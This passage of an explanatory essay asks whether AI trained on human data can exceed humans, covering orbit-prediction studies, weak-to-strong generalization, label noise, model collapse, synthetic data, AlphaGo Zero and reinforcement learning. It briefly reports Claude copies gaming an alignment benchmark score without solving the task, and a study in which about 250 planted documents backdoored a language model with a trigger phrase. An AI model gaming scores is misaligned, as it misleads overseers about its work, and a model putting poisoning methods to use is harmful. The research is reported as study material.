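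Combining existing facts has led to real discoveries. In 1986, the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off the blood supply to the fingers, to unusually thick blood, while another group showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. Nobody seemed to have connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support. A model that has read every medical journal could look for millions of such pairs. But combining existing facts would not have been enough for many of the greatest advances in science, and Abreu and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

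### Predicting things the writer did not know

Training data contain people's opinions and decisions, but also records of the world, which can contain information that the people who made them didn't understand.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes reverses direction. Brahe never found the laws behind this motion, though Johannes Kepler later used his records to show that planets move in ellipses. A model could be trained to predict the next position of Mars that Brahe will write down. What he writes depends on where Mars is, whatever he believes about planets, so training would reward any change that helps the model work out where Mars will be, even if this takes knowledge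 Brahe never had.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a forum post, makes the same argument about chess engine games posted online. To predict the next move perfectly, a model would have to play as well as the engines, which play far better than any person. A commenter gave the results sections of scientific papers as another example, noting that people would not need to do the experiments if they could predict the results.

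The argument seems correct that human authorship alone doesn't limit what can be learned from a text to what humans already know. But as both sources accept, it doesn't establish that training will find the deeper knowledge. There may be easier ways to predict the same records. For some 1,400 years before Brahe, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with an Earth-centered system of circles upon circles. A model trained on ordinary text would also gain very little by predicting Mars better, because tables of planetary positions are a tiny part of what people write.

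### Kepler without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried something very like Brahe's case. They trained a network with 109 million weights on the movements of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. They trained the network further on examples of the correct forces and tested it on new cases. A network that had already organised its predictions around Newton's law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When a program searched for the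 formula that best matched the predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in the output of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks often made mistakes when reconstructing the board from the moves so far, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had learned about as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move.

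In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so the network would learn to recover from small errors.

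Their network predicted the orbits well but didn't reliably learn Newton's law. When it was given the last 100 positions of a planet, its internal activity encoded the measurements of Kepler's ellipses almost perfectly and the force less well. When it was given only the last two, the reverse was true. The network given 100 positions predicted orbits better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two.

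These results only partly support the argument from Brahe. A network trained only on positions learned to model orbits as ellipses, which Brahe never did. But although it predicted well, it did not learn Newton's deeper law, which also explains tides and falling apples. Liu and colleagues got the network to learn that law by limiting it to two positions, and they chose that limit because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also had to know what a force was to look for one inside the network. A scientist trying to discover an unknown law would have neither piece of knowledge.

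These small networks were trained only on orbits, so they may not have needed to learn anything beyond the ellipses. The testing method is also disputed. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a model to test it can corrupt the physics it has learned, an objection that applies to the extra training Vafa and colleagues used. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the orbit studies as a sign that current language models are "not quite there yet", but says in a later note that such models have started to do original mathematics.

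A more direct test would be to train a model only on old text and see whether it can make discoveries that people made later. *Introducing talkie* describes a language model with 13 billion weights whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Its developers want to find out whether models like it can arrive at later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The question was still open when The Decoder covered the project in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, and the developers were planning larger models. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1931 than developers use to train today's best models.

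### Learning from a worse teacher

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger, more capable model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model usually outperformed the smaller one, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from one at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years before GPT-4.

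Researchers usually report the performance gap recovered, which compares the student with its teacher and with the same student trained on correct answers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student would have scored 90% if trained on correct answers, the student has recovered half of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that the GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap on language tasks, but much less when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

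The larger model can do this because it already knows a great deal from pretraining, so the labels only have to show which task it is supposed to do. Suppose a beginner in English sorts a thousand sentences into correct and incorrect piles and makes many mistakes. A native speaker who sees the piles will soon realise that the beginner was trying to sort them by grammar, and can then do it better.

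But a student that is flexible enough and trains for long enough could also learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Theorists have therefore looked for what prevents this. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, earlier explanations relied on the student having some advantage over its teacher, such as a larger network, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, or an early end to training. The paper proposes that a limited number of examples can be enough to prevent it, because the student then can't copy its teacher exactly.

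In simple mathematical models, a student can improve greatly on its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error of 0.01. An earlier theorem shows that a student in this kind of network can't do better than the square, and Oliveira and Paquette also identify conditions in which it doesn't improve on its teacher at all. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies cases where the teacher's error would not fall with more data, but the student's error falls as fast as any method could guarantee. Both results concern networks in which most of the weights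 are random and fixed, so they explain how the effect is possible but don't predict how large it will be in a language model.

Another approach is to throw away the teacher's worst labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether each label is correct, then trains the student only on the labels that seem reliable. The paper's title describes the result as "near-lossless". However, the method needs examples with known correct answers to train the small network.

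An experiment by Anthropic shows that such results can mislead. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of its researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a small teacher model and a somewhat larger student model. Copies of Claude then spent five more days on the problem, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But Anthropic says in its technical report that the copies sometimes found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the gain disappeared in production.

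Weak-to-strong generalization shows that a student model can do better than the labels it learns from, but not that it can surpass people. GPT-4 could do better than GPT-2's labels partly because it had read a vast amount of text by people who were better than GPT-2 at the same tasks. A model learning to do something no human can do would have no such text to draw on, as Burns and colleagues pointed out. They also noted that a strong model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small network's, because it has already learned to predict human mistakes in pretraining.

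## What do errors and machine-made data do to a model?

The student models in those experiments learned from a teacher that performed better than chance. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) used far worse data. For each correctly labelled image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 images with random labels. A random label is right one time in ten, so in the worst case only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. Their best network still identified 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set.

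The network could do this because the errors were spread roughly evenly across the wrong labels, so the correct label was still the most common. Of every 101 images of a seven, about 11 carried the label 7 and about 10 carried each of the other nine labels. Learning from such a small excess of correct labels took a lot of data. The network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000, mixed with half a million random ones, when there were 50.

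Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain networks come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories and the right label is still the most common. If there are *K* categories and a fraction η of the labels are wrong, the right label has a share of 1 − η and each wrong one has a share of η/(*K* − 1), so the right label is the most common as long as η is below (*K* − 1)/*K*. For ten digits, this limit is 90% wrong labels. The worst mixture in the MNIST experiment was just under it, at 90 out of 101, or 89%.

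Shared errors again do the most harm. When Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong digit more common in the labels than the other wrong digits, accuracy hardly changed until that wrong label was about as common as the right one.

A network can learn from data that are mostly wrong if the truth is the most common answer to each question. But there is so little text on some questions that a few bad documents can be the majority. In October 2025, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. Larger models needed no more of these documents than small ones, even though they had trained on far more clean text. The clean text probably offered no protection because it didn't contain the phrase.

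### Junk from social media

Text can also harm a model without being false. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, took four language models with between half a billion and 8 billion weights and gave them further pretraining on posts from Twitter, now called X. In the main comparison, the junk posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had none. Each model read about 1.2 million tokens of one kind or the other, followed by a short course of training in how to follow instructions. These are the scores of the largest model, Llama 3 8B, out of 100:

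| Test | Original model | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the commonest words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Tracking variables through a long text | 98.3 | 86.3 | 22.4 |

Across the four models, reasoning and the handling of long texts worsened by more than 0.3 on Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them. Statisticians usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Diluting the junk reduced the harm a lot. A half-junk mixture lowered Llama's science score by less than three points compared with the control posts.

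Answering without any reasoning accounted for 84% of the damaged model's failures on the science questions. Training on thousands of very short posts probably contributed to this, but the popularity of the posts also mattered. Junk selected by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10 for junk selected by length alone. Even after the researchers retrained the model on nearly five times as many tokens of ordinary instructions, it was still 17 points below the original.

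This is good evidence that bad data can make a small model worse, but it's less clear what it means for the largest models. The small models were trained on undiluted junk just before their instruction training, whereas a developer who trains on trillions of tokens mixes a few tweets with much more text of other kinds. Even the control posts did some harm. Xing and colleagues call the work a pilot study and leave open whether text from other platforms would have the same effect.

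### How model collapse happens

People now publish a lot of text written by language models, and later models may train on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, argue that this can lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models retains less information about the real data than the one before.

When each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare topics disappear first. Suppose that one sentence in a collection of 1,000 is about a rare disease, and a model learns the proportions perfectly. It then generates 1,000 sentences to train the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model will learn about the disease. If some sentences do mention it, it could still be lost in the next round. The shares of more common topics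 also drift up and down by chance, and if the process continues for long enough, only one topic will be left.

Real models also make errors that don't come from sampling. The network may be unable to represent some pattern in the data, or training may produce a poor approximation of it. The model then generates sentences that no person would have written, and the next model, trained on that output, learns those too.

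Shumailov and colleagues tested this by training OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. The model then read each passage of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and these continuations became the training text for the next generation. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

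Their method of generating text probably made matters worse, because it favoured the most probable continuations. Low-temperature sampling does the same, and Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that when each model was trained on the previous one's output, the models degraded faster at a lower temperature. This kind of sampling helped the networks that learned from weak chess players, but it removes rare facts along with blunders, so a collection of text can be poor training data even if its individual sentences are better than average.

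### What happens when people keep the real data?

In the worst-case experiments, each model's output replaces everything that came before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories and compared two policies. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse. When the new stories joined the originals and all the earlier copies, the models did as well as the first one or slightly better. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment used machine-made data from the start.)

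A simple calculation shows why the two policies differ so much. Suppose you estimate an average from a batch of measurements, then draw a new batch of the same size from the fitted model and average that. The new average has the error of the first plus an error of its own. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, note that in general an estimate from such synthetic data has twice the variance of one from the real data. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds as much variance as the first estimate had. But if all the batches are kept, the batch added in round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its error moves the average by only 1/*i* as much and adds only 1/*i*² as much variance. The total variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first estimate, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

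There is also a case in between, in which the synthetic batches keep growing but people throw the old data away. The table gives the variance for all three, counting the first model's as 1:

| Models in the series | Replace the data | Replace them with ever larger batches | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping all the data prevents a disaster, but the synthetic data in this example still don't help. Someone who used only the first batch would have a variance of 1. Keeping all the data also worked less well for pictures. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of models this way on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly. Faces from later models varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

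Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Strong Model Collapse*, for a simplified kind of network, that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the optimists, but Dohmatob and colleagues compare the mixture with an equal amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing from one generation to the next. A model trained on a mixture can do worse than one trained only on real data without its error growing indefinitely over generations.

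Much of the dispute over model collapse is about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which a model's error doubled and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other cited it as evidence that collapse had not happened.

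Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophe for large models, because developers keep their old data and get better at filtering new data. They expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and they warn that the loss may fall mainly on minority groups. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though Schaeffer and several of his collaborators had done some of the research they were judging. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives a somewhat more pessimistic assessment. It reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, but it also lists accumulating real data among the remedies.

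Rare material matters more for superintelligence than its share of the data suggests. When a scientific idea is new, only one or two people have written it down. A model that has lost the rare material might still write fluent emails, but it would be unlikely to produce a new scientific idea.

### Why copying gives no direction

Keeping the real data can stop a series of models from getting worse, but it isn't enough to make them better. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) argues that a model can't improve just by learning to reproduce its own output.

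Suppose a coin comes up heads 70% of the time, but a model gives heads a probability of 60%. The model generates millions of imaginary tosses, of which 60% are heads, and a successor trains on them. If the successor also settles on 60%, its average penalty is 0.673. If it settles on the true figure of 70%, its average penalty is 0.696. Training therefore pushes the successor away from the truth and back to its parent's mistake. In general, if *Q* stands for the parent's probabilities and *R* for the successor's, then

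average penalty = H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*).

H(*Q*) is the unpredictability of the parent's output, which the successor can't change. D(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far the successor differs from the parent and is zero only when the two are identical, so an exact copy gets the best possible score. A successor may still differ from its parent because of sampling error, but nothing makes such a change more likely to be an improvement.

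An earlier version of the paper claimed that collapse must follow if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, and that every round of pure self-training removes at least some fixed amount of variety. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* passed that version's conclusion on to a wide audience. Zenil's current version withdraws both claims as too strong. The second can't be right because a model that always produces the same output has no variety left to lose.

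The first claim fails because the effects of outside data add up. Suppose that in each round the new model is a weighted average of the old model and the truth, and call the weight on the truth α. A round with a weight of α leaves a fraction 1 − α of the error, so after *t* rounds the fraction left is

(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α*ₜ*).

If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, but the error still disappears in the end because the product 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … cancels to 1/(*t* + 1). If the weights are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which never falls below a half, so at least half of the error remains.

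| Rounds | Error left with weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Error left with weights 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |

Both sets of weights shrink toward zero, but the sum of the first grows without limit, while the sum of the second never exceeds 0.65. Judging whether a series of models will keep matching reality therefore requires looking at all the outside evidence the series has received, not just the latest share.

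The calculation assumes that each model reproduces its mixture perfectly. With a limited number of samples, variety is also lost. Zenil shows that if a model trains only on *N* samples of its predecessor's output, the expected variety falls by a fraction 1/*N* in each round. Half of it would be gone after about 700 rounds with 1,000 samples, or about 700 million rounds with a billion. The error still disappears completely if the number of samples grows faster than the weight on outside data shrinks and the sum of those weights grows without limit.

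Zenil concludes that a series of models needs a corrective signal, meaning evidence from outside a model's own output that can show the model is wrong. A failed experiment, a sensor reading or a proof checker can provide this evidence, so people don't have to write it, even if machines wrote nearly all of the training text. More human writing may be of little use if it repeats what the model already represents. The Twitter experiment gives a small example of how outside correction can help. When Xing and colleagues had a damaged model criticise its own answers and try again, it made even more mistakes, while criticism from a stronger model largely repaired its reasoning.

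This is a convincing argument against the idea that a language model could become superintelligent by training on its own output. It doesn't justify the paper's full title, which says that the singularity is not near "Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". Zenil uses this term for a search for short, explicit programs that could have produced the data. Such a search might be useful, but the equations require only some corrective signal, and Zenil accepts that neural networks can use tools and help design experiments. Zenil sees a harder problem in that a system that improves at everything would eventually have to improve its own tests too.

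### How much human text is left?

The limited supply of human text gives developers a reason to use machine-made text. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the top of that range. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032, which fits Chan and colleagues' warning about the years after 2028.

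Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion a year later. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, some of them synthetic. That is about 25 times as much as Meta used for its first Llama model two years earlier, but only about an eighth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. Another 25-fold increase would take developers well past that estimate. They could still train on the same text again, buy private text or use video, but they could no longer count on simply collecting more.

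They have also become much choosier. In 2024, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had a language model grade a sample of web pages for educational value. They trained a small program to imitate the grades and used it to cut a collection of 15 trillion tokens down to 1.3 trillion. Of two models trained on equal amounts of text, the one trained on the selected pages scored 57% on a science test, against 46% for the one trained on text from the full collection.

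A filter can also turn a model's own output into better training data. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a filter removes 80% of its wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, 54 right and 8 wrong ones remain, so 87% of the filtered collection is correct. A successor trained to imitate this collection will answer similar questions more accurately than the original model. Zenil's equation still holds, but the successor is copying the filtered answers, and the filter has provided the corrective signal.

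Other developers have models rewrite human text. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, tested this in 2025 while developing its model Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the same encyclopedia text answered 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 29%. The rewordings made the facts easier to learn without adding new ones.

Microsoft went further with phi-4, a fairly small model released in December 2024. About 40% of its pretraining mixture was synthetic, and much of this came from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. To make the synthetic data, Microsoft started from carefully chosen human passages, and it ran the generated code to check that it worked. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, by 56% to 51%, and on competition mathematics, by 80% to 75%. But on a test of obscure facts it got only 3% right, against 39%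 for GPT-4o. A small network can't store as many facts as a large one, so the synthetic data are not the only reason for that gap. Still, a model can practise algebra on invented problems, but it can't learn a minor poet's birthplace that way if its training text never mentions the poet.

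## How far can machines get without human examples?

Machine-made data can teach a model something new when a reliable check separates good work from bad. Board games have such a check because the rules determine who has won. Google's DeepMind used this to train AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than all of the company's earlier Go programs, which had started by imitating human players.

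### Learning from search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a loop of search, play and retraining. The loop relies on a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every turn of a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of *Q* + *U*, where

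*U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the average estimate for the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have already tried it. The program therefore starts with moves to which the network gave a high probability. But a move's *U* shrinks each time the program tries it, so the results of looking further ahead gradually come to matter more than the network's first guess. After the simulations, the program plays one of the moves it tried most often.

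These moves are usually much better than the network's own first choices, so the network can learn from them. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but 960 of the 1,600 simulations chose it. Training pushes that probability towards 60%. It also pushes the network's estimate for each position towards the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from, and the loop repeats. It can start from random weights because every game has a winner, so even games between two very weak players provide some evidence about which positions are good.

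After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games, and had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Part of that margin came from AlphaGo Zero's better network design rather than from its doing without human data. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the same design and training method, but started from human games and used some hand-made features of the position. It had beaten top professionals by 60 games to 0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

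Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to predict human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. Yet the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first day. Like any pure imitator, the human-trained network had learned people's weaker moves along with their good ones. The self-taught program had never seen a human move, but its predictions matched professionals' moves about half the time, so Go players had evidently found much of what it found. It rediscovered several of their standard corner sequences and later came to favor variations that were new to Go.

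*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, then beat it in a 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws. Chess programmers complained that the conditions handicapped Stockfish, but in a further 1,000 games that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. It therefore met Ashby's 1952 condition that the machine should win by judging positions better, not just by calculating further ahead.

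### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, a network design that matched the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important, which was used in training. People also invented the learning method, based the network on designs for recognising images, and supplied a great deal of computing power. During AlphaZero's four hours of chess training, 5,000 specialised chips played the practice games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

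Nothing on this list specifies which moves are good. AlphaGo Zero learned that from its own games and played better than programs that started from human games, so the data claim doesn't apply to it.

A defender of the "garbage in, garbage out" argument can reply that Go is unusual. A program can use its rules to work out exactly what any move leads to, with very little computation, and to determine the winner without error. Nobody can write down the rules of a living cell or an economy so completely. How much AlphaGo Zero's success matters for superintelligence therefore depends on how many other subjects let a program predict and judge outcomes this quickly and accurately.

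### Rewards for language models

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests come fairly close. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One common method then compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

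If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successes have an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakness of this method. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all eight more than 99% of the time. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty, because whenever it played itself, one side won. A language model may never solve a hard problem, so it can get no help with the problems it most needs to learn from.

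People usually choose the problems too, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model set its own. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. Given two of these three, the model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

The model also earns a reward for setting good problems. If it solves a problem in a fraction *r* of its attempts, the reward is 1 − *r*, except that problems it always solves or never solves earn nothing. A problem it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. As the model improves, it must set harder problems to earn the same reward. The rule also gives no reward for problems that are pure noise to the model, like the scrambled rows in the experiments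 on epiplexity.

Two models with 7 billion weights practised only on these code puzzles, but their average scores in mathematics rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. On mathematics and coding combined, the method slightly outperformed earlier methods that used tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Zhao and colleagues added no further data, but the name *Absolute Zero* is misleading because both models had already read an enormous amount of human text and code in pretraining. Among models specialised in code, larger ones also gained more, which may mean that the method depends heavily on the abilities a model starts with.

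### Does the training add new abilities?

A month earlier, several of the same researchers had published the best-known argument that reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining has left in a model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured abilities with pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

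pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues found that models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The researchers concluded that training makes a model find its good solutions more often but lose some of the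 rare ones.

The original models were mostly not just guessing. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that the original model rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with sound reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could solve more problems than it could before training, even with many attempts. They limit their conclusion to current methods and think more training or better exploration might change the result.

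If they are right, this supports the data claim less than it seems. A solution that turns up once in 500 attempts is within the original model's abilities, but a person may never have written it. The model may have combined things it read in a way nobody had tried. With a reliable check, even a model without reinforcement learning could go beyond its data by making many attempts and keeping the ones that pass. This is Ashby's method of random production and selection.

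Other experiments suggest that training can add abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The original model failed some logic puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained one often solved them. The gains were smallest in subjects where the original model was already good, such as mathematics.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports a pattern that could reconcile the two sides. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on invented arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the networks had seen. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. When the reinforcement learning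 used problems that needed 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 rose on those problems and on ones that needed up to 20, which the original network could hardly ever solve.

This suggests that a model can extend its abilities by practising problems slightly harder than those it can already solve reliably. As it improves, developers can give it harder ones. But the networks still needed some relevant pretraining. When the researchers set the problems in an unfamiliar context, reinforcement learning failed if that context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, and worked well at 1%.

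*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) makes a related distinction between having all the skills a problem requires and being able to combine them. In tests on three small models, some had mastered every separate skill but never produced a complete solution, so they had no success to learn from. After modest training on examples of combining the skills, reinforcement learning led to large improvements. Consistent with this, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the starting model already has a reasonable probability of producing good answers.

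Cai and colleagues used a similar remedy on five language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they also gave each model a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of its abilities, and repeated the process three times, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. But the solutions came from a teacher model. A frontier model may have no better model to learn from, in which case it would have to get its first successes through luck, easier versions of the problem or human help.

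Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning with surprisingly small changes to what it writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 120 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. It solved 10% of them on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions made up only about 4% of the text but produced about 90% of the improvement. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the improvement.

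Training may add more than it first appears to, because a few choices can decide whether a proof succeeds, just as one bad move can lose a chess game. When the researchers used the original model's most probable tokens at the same kinds of places, they got much less of the improvement, so the trained model had learned something about which choices to make. The main test used only one model, with 4 billion weights.

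It is still unclear how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could then solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with, and puzzles that needed unfamiliar arrangements of steps. In *OMEGA* (2025), however, training greatly improved performance on familiar kinds of mathematics problem but left it near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. Inventing a strategy matters more for superintelligence than combining known steps. But the experiments used fairly small models and short training, so they can't establish a limit for the largest models.

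### Problems nobody has solved

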